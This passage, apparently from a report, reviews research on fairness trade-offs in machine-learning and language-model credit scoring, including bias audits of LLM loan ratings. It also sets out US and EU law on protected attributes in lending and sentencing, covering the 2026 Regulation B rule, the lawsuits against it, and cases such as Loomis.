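A lender that switches to XGBoost and closes the gap at the same time earns more than it did before, but one that already uses XGBoost gives up about 0.6% of its profit to close the gap.

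Without separate thresholds, the new model barely narrows the gap, and it may widen differences in price. *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, studied this in American mortgages. According to *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2024), by Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, the mortgage study found that machine learning increased the difference between the interest rates of black and Hispanic borrowers and those of white and Asian borrowers. White and Asian borrowers benefited more from machine learning.

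A flexible model can have this effect either by finding real default patterns that logistic regression misses or by triangulating, which means combining permitted variables into a substitute for race.

More people can gain in one group than in another even if the group averages stay the same. Suppose logistic regression predicts a 70% chance of repaying for 100 people in each of two groups, and this is correct on average in both. A better model might raise the prediction to 75% for 75 people in the first group and lower it to 55% for the other 25. In the second group, it might raise the prediction to 85% for 25 people and lower it to 65% for the other 75. The average is still 70% in both groups, but 75 people gain in the first group and only 25 in the second.

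Meursault and colleagues point out that Fuster and colleagues count anyone whose credit score rises as a winner, but some of those people will default on a loan they would not have received under the old model. Similarly, a lower score may protect some of the people counted as losers from a loan they would default on.

The effect of using a model also depends on what it replaces. Hurlin and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Butler, Mayer and Weston of people who applied for a car loan and a higher credit card limit in the same year. Butler and colleagues found strong racial discrimination in car loans, where applicants deal with staff, but none in credit cards, where computers tend to make the decisions. Automation doesn't always help, though. Bartlett and colleagues found similar racial differences in interest rates at fintech companies and at other lenders.

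People with thin credit files could gain more than most from a better model, but only if the lender has other data to base the prediction on. Hurlin and colleagues cite work by Berg and colleagues in which lenders used advanced models and unconventional data to include small borrowers whom standard methods overlook. Meursault and colleagues left out people whose credit files appear only intermittently, so their estimates provide little evidence about applicants with thin files.

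### Finding the variable behind a gap

Hurlin and colleagues developed a method for lenders that want to keep their existing model. It has three steps:

1. Use a chi-squared test to check whether the gap between groups is larger than chance would explain.
2. Give every applicant the same value for one variable, such as savings, and run the test again without retraining the model. If the gap is no longer significant, that variable is a candidate for the cause.
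3. Among the variables and values that pass the test, choose the one that reduces accuracy or profit the least.

Researchers tried the method on the German Credit dataset, with gender as the protected attribute. Most models trained without gender passed the tests, but a neural network failed. A decision tree that had passed also failed once they changed the range of settings tried in training. A lender could plausibly have used either version of the tree.

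The failing tree had six candidate variables, including savings, credit history and whether the applicant had a telephone. Treating everyone as having no telephone raised the p-value for equal approval rates from 0.02 to 0.52 and lowered the AUC only from 0.839 to 0.833. Removing a variable and retraining the model worked less well. The tree still failed when retrained without credit history, without purpose or without savings, and removing account status cut its AUC to 0.673.

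The researchers also tracked the cost of wrong decisions, which rose by an average of 11.5% to 14.5% across 12 fixes for the tree, depending on how much more a default counted than a lost customer. One fix, which gave every loan the same purpose, lowered the cost by 9% when a default counted twice as much as a lost customer.

These results are better evidence of how the method works than of how women are treated, because German Credit doesn't reliably show each borrower's sex. Hurlin and colleagues also trained and tested the models on the same 1,000 records, which makes the models look more accurate than they are.

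Their second dataset, on credit card customers in Taiwan in 2005, is more reliable. They tested the models on 8,575 people who were not in the training data. Only XGBoost and a neural network had significantly different approval rates for women and men. Giving everyone the same previous payment amount removed the significant difference for XGBoost and lowered its AUC only from 0.770 to 0.767. Another fix, which gave everyone the same bill, raised the cost of wrong decisions by 3%.

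A lender can pass the test and still approve men and women at different rates. In German Credit, which has 310 women and 690 men and where about three quarters of applicants are approved, the test detects a gap only when the approval rates differ by almost 6 percentage points. With the larger set of Taiwanese records, the limit is about 2 points. A small lender could therefore pass with a gap that a larger one would have to fix. The researchers also tried many values on the same records they used for the final test, so some of the fixes may work less well on new applicants.

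### When the fairest model approves everyone

*An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (Giang, Doan and colleagues, 2024) is a wider benchmark on five datasets, with sex as the protected attribute. It compares six fairness methods with four simple models: a decision tree, naive Bayes, a small neural network and nearest neighbours. It concludes that the fairness methods balance accuracy and fairness better than ordinary models, and singles out AdaFair, a boosting method that tracks fairness during training.

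In four of the five datasets, however, a model with no gap in approvals had a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good borrowers and the share of bad borrowers that a model classifies correctly, so a model that gives everyone the same answer scores 0.5. Three of these models approved everyone and one refused everyone. One of the three that approved everyone was AdaFair, on a dataset from a 2009 competition. Giang and colleagues describe its performance on that dataset as superior, but about 26% of the loans made by a lender that used it would default.

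AdaFair did better on the Taiwanese card data. The study reports only accuracy, but accuracy, balanced accuracy and the 22% default rate are together enough to calculate how many of 1,000 customers each model would approve.

| | Decision tree | AdaFair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.8% | 81.6% |
| Approved, pay | 638 | 741 |
| Approved, default | 131 | 146 |
| Gap in approval rates between women and men | 3.1 points | 0.6 points |

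Compared with the decision tree, AdaFair approves 103 more people who pay and 15 more who default. It is therefore more profitable as long as a default costs the lender less than about seven times what it earns from a customer who pays. But the decision tree is a weak baseline, and the benchmark includes no ordinary boosting model. On a cleaned version of the same data, Hurlin and colleagues' ordinary models were up to 81.4% accurate, almost exactly as accurate as AdaFair. AdaFair's advantage over the tree may come from boosting rather than from the fairness method.

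Giang and colleagues used a single split of each dataset and left the simple models at their default settings. On data from a Central Asian fintech company, AdaFair was right 99.4% of the time, which is implausibly high for credit prediction and suggests that one of the columns reveals the outcome.

### Language models as credit scorers

*Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten open large language models could assess loan applications written out as text, using records from Ghana, Germany and the United States. The models came from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and from FinMA, a family trained on financial data. All three families are well behind today's best models.

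None of the ten models predicted as well as logistic regression when they were given no examples and the records were plain lists of fields and values. Most did no better than a rule that approves or refuses everyone. The financial models had no clear advantage.

Azime and colleagues presented loan applications in several formats, from computer code to ordinary sentences. Two of the formats closest to natural language tended to improve predictions but widened the gaps between women and men. Showing a model two to eight solved examples, balanced by gender, improved its performance by 5% to 60%, but the effect on fairness varied between countries.

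The gender gap estimates in this study are imprecise. The Ghanaian data contain 614 applicants, of whom only about 123 were in the test set. If a model approved 70% of those 123, the margin of error on the gap would be at least 16 percentage points.

Other studies change only the applicant's identity. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) gave a language model mortgage applications with typically black or typically white names. The model approved more applications as credit scores rose. After adjustment for income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and location, neither its approvals nor its confidence differed significantly by race.

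Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to rate applications for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100. Each application stated the applicant's race, gender, age group, citizenship and education. Every applicant earned $50,000 a year, had a credit score of 680 and had made no late payments in five years. Each model rated all 32 combinations of traits ten times, and the average rating was 77.3.

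| Comparison | Average difference in rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black compared with white | +0.94 | 0.31 to 1.58 |
| Women compared with men | +0.53 | 0.26 to 0.81 |
| "Old" compared with "young" | −0.41 | −0.71 to −0.10 |
| Degree compared with no degree | +1.54 | 0.66 to 2.42 |

Of the 18 models, 16 rated women higher and 14 rated black applicants higher. Claude Sonnet 5 was among those that rated black applicants lower. White men without degrees had the lowest average rating (75.9), about 3 points below black women with degrees.

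A difference of one point changes the lender's decision only for applicants close to the cutoff. If 2% of applicants have ratings less than a point below the cutoff, a gain of 0.94 points will raise a group's approval rate by about 2 percentage points. Chupilkin tested only one financial profile, so the effect could be larger or smaller for applicants with other finances.

Neither of these experiments includes repayment data, so they measure unequal treatment rather than accuracy. In the loan audit by Coots and colleagues, a model without race or gender overestimated women's risk and underestimated black borrowers' risk. If the same were true of other lenders, rating women higher would make the language models more accurate, while rating black applicants higher would make them less accurate.

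Researchers know less about pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN, which are built for tables instead of text. Azime and colleagues left them out because their study examined ways to turn tables into text.

### Race, gender and age side by side

The costs below come from studies that define profit differently, so a lower figure for one attribute doesn't mean that fairness costs less for that attribute. For the language models, the table gives differences in treatment because these studies didn't measure the cost of removing them.

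| Attribute | Study | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Hardt and colleagues | US credit scores from 2003 | Profit falls by 6.5% under equal opportunity, 19.2% under equalized odds and 29.7% under demographic parity |
| Race | Fuster and colleagues | US mortgages | Machine learning widens the gap in interest rates |
| Race | *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* | Mortgage decisions by a language model | No significant gap in approvals |
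| Race | Chupilkin | Loan ratings by 18 language models | Black applicants rated 0.94 points higher |
| Gender | Hurlin and colleagues | Credit cards in Taiwan | Making the gap statistically insignificant lowers AUC from 0.770 to 0.767 with one fix, and raises the cost of errors by 3% with another |
| Gender | Giang and colleagues | Credit cards in Taiwan | AdaFair has a gap of 0.6 points and is about as accurate as good ordinary models |
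| Gender | Azime and colleagues | Loan predictions by ten language models | Gaps vary with the wording of the application |
| Gender | Chupilkin | Loan ratings by 18 language models | Women rated 0.53 points higher |
| Age | Kozodoi and colleagues | Seven credit datasets, under-25s and others | Profit falls by 4.9% to get the error-rate gap below 20 points, and by more than 35% to close it |
| Age | Chupilkin | Loan ratings by 18 language models | "Old" applicants rated 0.41 points lower |
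| None (area income) | Meursault and colleagues | US credit files | Simulated profit falls by about 0.6% under equal opportunity |

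## The law on protected attributes in lending and sentencing

Many of the methods that narrow a gap between groups with the least loss of accuracy use a separate threshold for each group. In the United States, a lender that sets thresholds by race or sex will generally break the law, even if it only wants to reduce a disparity.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact, the other main theory of discrimination in American law, covers practices that are neutral on their face, and plaintiffs don't have to prove intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court first accepted such a claim in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, where an employer required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs.

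Courts usually consider a disparate-impact claim in three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice harms a protected group disproportionately.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would meet that need with a smaller disparity.

In the loan example, the lender approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, so the plaintiff can easily meet the first step, showing a disparity. The lender can reply that its score predicts repayment and that it loses money on anyone who scores below 0.6. The plaintiff then needs an alternative. Separate thresholds for the two groups would not work, because they approve people in group B while refusing equally risky people in group A. If the groups are races, the refused applicants have a claim of disparate treatment.

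The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lending law has no such clause, but its general ban on discrimination probably has the same effect.

The two theories also differ in which lenders they cover. A bank that deliberately ignores group B's records may refuse the same people as a bank that never collected them, but only the first bank has committed disparate treatment. Without disparate-impact liability, applicants therefore have to prove the bank's intent.

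### Race, sex and age in a credit score

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 originally covered only sex and marital status. Since 1976 it has also prohibited credit discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and its current commentary, in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), allows a statistical credit score to include age but no other protected attribute.

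The ban applies even when using the attribute would help the disadvantaged group. If a model that leaves out sex overestimates women's risk, as in the audit by Coots and colleagues, an American lender can't fix the error by adding sex to the model. It has to find other variables that explain the difference.

A separate rule allows a scoring system to use age only if the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", meaning that the lender builds it from real repayment data and regularly checks that it still works. Even then, age can't count against elderly applicants (those aged 62 or over). The lender must give them at least as many points for age as its experience justifies, and at least as many as the most favoured younger group gets.

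Suppose a lender gives applicants in their fifties 20 points for age, more than it gives anyone younger. It must then give a 70-year-old at least 20 points, even if 70-year-olds default more often, but it could give a 22-year-old 5. The rule gives no such protection to the under-25s whom Kozodoi and colleagues studied.

A lender without a qualifying scoring system can consider age only to assess something relevant to the loan, such as whether an applicant will retire before paying it off. Lenders with or without such a system may favour elderly applicants.

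### The 2026 change to Regulation B

From 1977, Regulation B also recognized disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". Its commentary gave the example of a minimum income requirement for an overdraft, which might exclude more women than men but would probably be legal if income predicted repayment.

On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule that removed the effects test from Regulation B and added a statement that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not provide for it. The rule took effect on 21 July. A neutral criterion now violates Regulation B only if it works as a proxy for a protected attribute and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disfavour people on that basis.

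The CFPB bases its argument mainly on ECOA's wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that antidiscrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and federal employment law similarly refers to actions that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. ECOA only forbids a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant" on certain grounds, which the bureau reads as a ban on disparate treatment alone.

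The bureau also argues on practical grounds that lenders who fear liability for unequal results may consider race or sex when they set their policies, which ECOA was meant to prevent. They may also avoid new products because they can't predict the effects on each group. The bureau mentions constitutional concerns about disparate-impact liability but reaches no conclusion on them. An executive order of April 2025 had already told federal agencies to eliminate such liability as far as possible.

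Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Opponents had several arguments from the text and history of the law:

- A Senate report on the 1976 amendments told courts and agencies that they could look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and cited *Griggs*.
- When courts set punitive damages under ECOA, they consider how far a violation was intentional, which implies that some violations are not.
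- Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination.

The bureau answers that a committee report can't override the statute's text, and that the damages clause may refer to degrees of intent, such as recklessness. By its count, two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA covers disparate impact and two have assumed so, but none closely analysed its wording.

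*Inclusive Communities* also poses a problem for the CFPB. In that case, the Supreme Court held that a second section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims too, although the section has no language about effects and is worded much like ECOA. The CFPB distinguishes the case because the section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race and the other protected traits, an exemption that would be pointless if only disparate treatment were illegal. ECOA has no comparable exemption. But the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after it first passed the section.

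Opponents also disputed the practical reason, noting that the proposal gave no examples of lenders using protected attributes to avoid liability. Some argued that loans, unlike college places, are not in fixed supply. The simulation by Meursault and colleagues fits this argument, because more people in lower-income areas qualified and everyone who had previously qualified still did. But under the most profitable equal opportunity rule in the loan example, 54 fewer people in group A are approved.

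The rule also narrowed an exception that had let lenders openly consider protected attributes. Under ECOA, a for-profit lender can run a special purpose credit program for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Such programs can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility. They can use other protected attributes, such as age, only if the lender has evidence that each participant would have been refused credit because of that attribute.

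### The lawsuits

Two groups of plaintiffs are challenging the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy and two fair-lending consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They argue that the bureau misread ECOA, exceeded its authority and broke the procedural law for federal agencies. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they also argue that the rule is invalid because of how the bureau's acting director was appointed.

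The plaintiffs did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to block the rule while the case continues, so it is in force. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that both sides have agreed to seek a decision without a trial, and that the last brief is due on 12 January 2027. It expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well agree with the bureau. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig is less sure how the courts will rule.

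The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second case on 29 October, in federal court in Massachusetts. Their lawyers include the National Consumer Law Center. Its press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), describes disparate-impact liability as a ban on policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. Because the two cases are in different circuits, the appeals courts could disagree.

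Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a borrower can still argue that ECOA itself covers disparate impact. But the Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

### Where disparate-impact claims survive

Other federal agencies have taken the same position as the CFPB. On 7 August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims under federal antidiscrimination law. The commission enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders.

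Mortgage lenders can still face such claims because the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act stands and private plaintiffs can sue under the Act. The change to Regulation B therefore matters most for car loans, credit cards, personal loans and small-business credit.

States can also enforce their own laws. On 17 September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on lending, housing and employment, affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

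New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. The association claims that the rule lets a plaintiff rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't require the plaintiff to show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful (summarized in Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). In housing and home lending, the business also has to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed.

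The Mortgage Bankers Association argues that the safest way for lenders to comply with New Jersey's disparate-impact rules is to make race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids. Its lawyers call the state's approach "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation", according to Lee (2026), in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*. No court had tested these claims when the association filed its suit. Their strength depends partly on whether lenders can narrow racial gaps without using race in individual decisions.

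### Less discriminatory alternatives

A less discriminatory alternative is a legal use of the trade-off curve. The question is whether another model would serve the lender about as well with a smaller gap. A lender can look for one as follows:

1. Train many models with different variables, settings or fairness penalties.
2. Discard those that predict or earn much less than the current model.
3. Measure the gap between groups for each remaining model, inferring race if there is no record of it.
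4. Choose the model with the smallest gap.

The chosen model scores applicants without using the protected attribute. In their search, for example, Coston and colleagues found simple models with smaller racial gaps than COMPAS and nearly the same performance.

New data can have the same effect. In the example of groups E and F, a short credit history meant different things in the two groups. Suppose the lender also asks how long applicants have held their jobs, and the answers perfectly separate the two kinds of short history. The lender can then approve the same 60 extra people in group F as a model that knows each applicant's group, while giving everyone with the same answers the same decision.

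Even this approach carries some legal risk. If the lender added the variable to help group F, someone could argue that it is an intentional proxy under the new Regulation B. Job tenure has an obvious business purpose, so it would be much easier to defend than hair length, which led Lipton and colleagues' hiring model to select more women.

A successful search proves that an alternative exists, but a failed search is only weak evidence that none does, because the lender may have tried the wrong models. Wilms and Heitz point out that this applies to any search over a restricted set of models, and they propose using the Pareto frontier as an outer limit instead. If the lender's rule is already on the frontier, no other rule based on the same information can match its utility with a smaller gap.

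The lender in the loan example could make this argument, because its single threshold is on the frontier for profit. But the argument would fail if a court measured the lender's needs by accuracy, since the threshold is not on the frontier for accuracy.

A lender's rule can fall short of the frontier even if no better lawful alternative exists, because the frontier includes rules with separate thresholds for each group. Suppose a court would expect the lender to accept a 5% loss of profit. In the loan example, separate thresholds would narrow the gap between groups by 10 points at that loss, but the same reduction with a single threshold would lose 25% of profit. To do better lawfully, the lender would need a different score, and the frontier doesn't show whether one can be built without using the protected attribute.

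The frontier also depends on what the lender knows about its applicants. A plaintiff could accept the calculation but argue that the lender should have collected better data, such as rent payments. Wilms and Heitz describe another test, which uses the disputed model's size, the amount of data used to train it, and samples of the training and test data to estimate whether a better model exists. Both approaches rely on estimates, which puts whoever has the burden of proof at a disadvantage. New Jersey places that burden on mortgage lenders.

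### Race and sex in sentencing

ECOA doesn't apply to courts. The main limit on risk assessment in criminal justice is the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which mostly concerns disparate treatment. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a black man on death row relied on a study showing that killers of white victims in Georgia were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as killers of black victims. The Supreme Court assumed the study was sound but ruled against him because he hadn't proved that anyone in his case had acted with discriminatory purpose. A challenge based on a gap in COMPAS error rates would probably fail for the same reason. State law can go further. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants rely on statistical disparities without proving intent.

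Courts apply different standards to race, sex and age:

| Attribute | What the government must show | Likely result for a risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Race | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Almost certainly can't be an input |
| Sex | The rule is substantially related to an important goal | Unsettled |
| Age | The rule has a rational basis | Can be an input |

Separate thresholds by race would have to meet the strictest of these standards, and so would the race-aware scores that Skeem and Lowenkamp tested, even though those scores improved calibration. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Supreme Court sided with a Texas man who was sentenced to death after his own lawyer called an expert who testified that being black made the prisoner more likely to be violent. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the law punishes people for what they do, not who they are.

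A real statistical difference between the sexes may not be enough to justify treating them differently under the law. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state's figures showed that 2% of men aged 18 to 20 had been arrested for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. The Supreme Court found the connection between sex and drunk driving too weak to justify treating all young men differently. Using sex in a recidivism tool might pass the same test if leaving it out makes the scores inaccurate for both sexes.

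The best-known case on this point is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's permission. COMPAS rated him high-risk, and the trial judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he couldn't examine the proprietary formula, the score described groups instead of him as an individual, and COMPAS took his gender into account.

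The court rejected all three arguments. On gender, it reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored the difference would misclassify both. In its view, using gender for accuracy served both defendants and the justice system. It also found no evidence that the judge had relied on gender in choosing the sentence. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the court didn't decide whether using gender would pass the test in the table. The court also assumed that including gender makes the scores accurate, but in the Broward County data, COMPAS still overstated women's risk.

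But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons for the sentence. It also required reports containing COMPAS scores to carry warnings, including that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

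### Sensitive data under the EU's AI Act

European data-protection law restricts the use of data on race or ethnic origin, health, religion and several other traits, which makes it hard for a lender to test its model for racial bias. The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals and some tools that predict reoffending. As passed, Article 10(5) lets a provider process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

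- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonyms.
- Only authorized people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- The provider doesn't pass the data to anyone else.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
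- The provider's records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data would not have worked.

Sex and age are not on the restricted list, so a provider can test for bias on those attributes under the ordinary data-protection rules. For race, the provider must delete the data, so the exception is better suited to an audit or a training method than to group thresholds, which need the attribute for every new applicant. The exception also doesn't make it lawful to treat applicants differently by race.

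In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this provision with a new Article 4a. It would extend the exception to organizations that use AI systems, such as a bank that uses another company's credit-scoring system, and to systems that are not high-risk.
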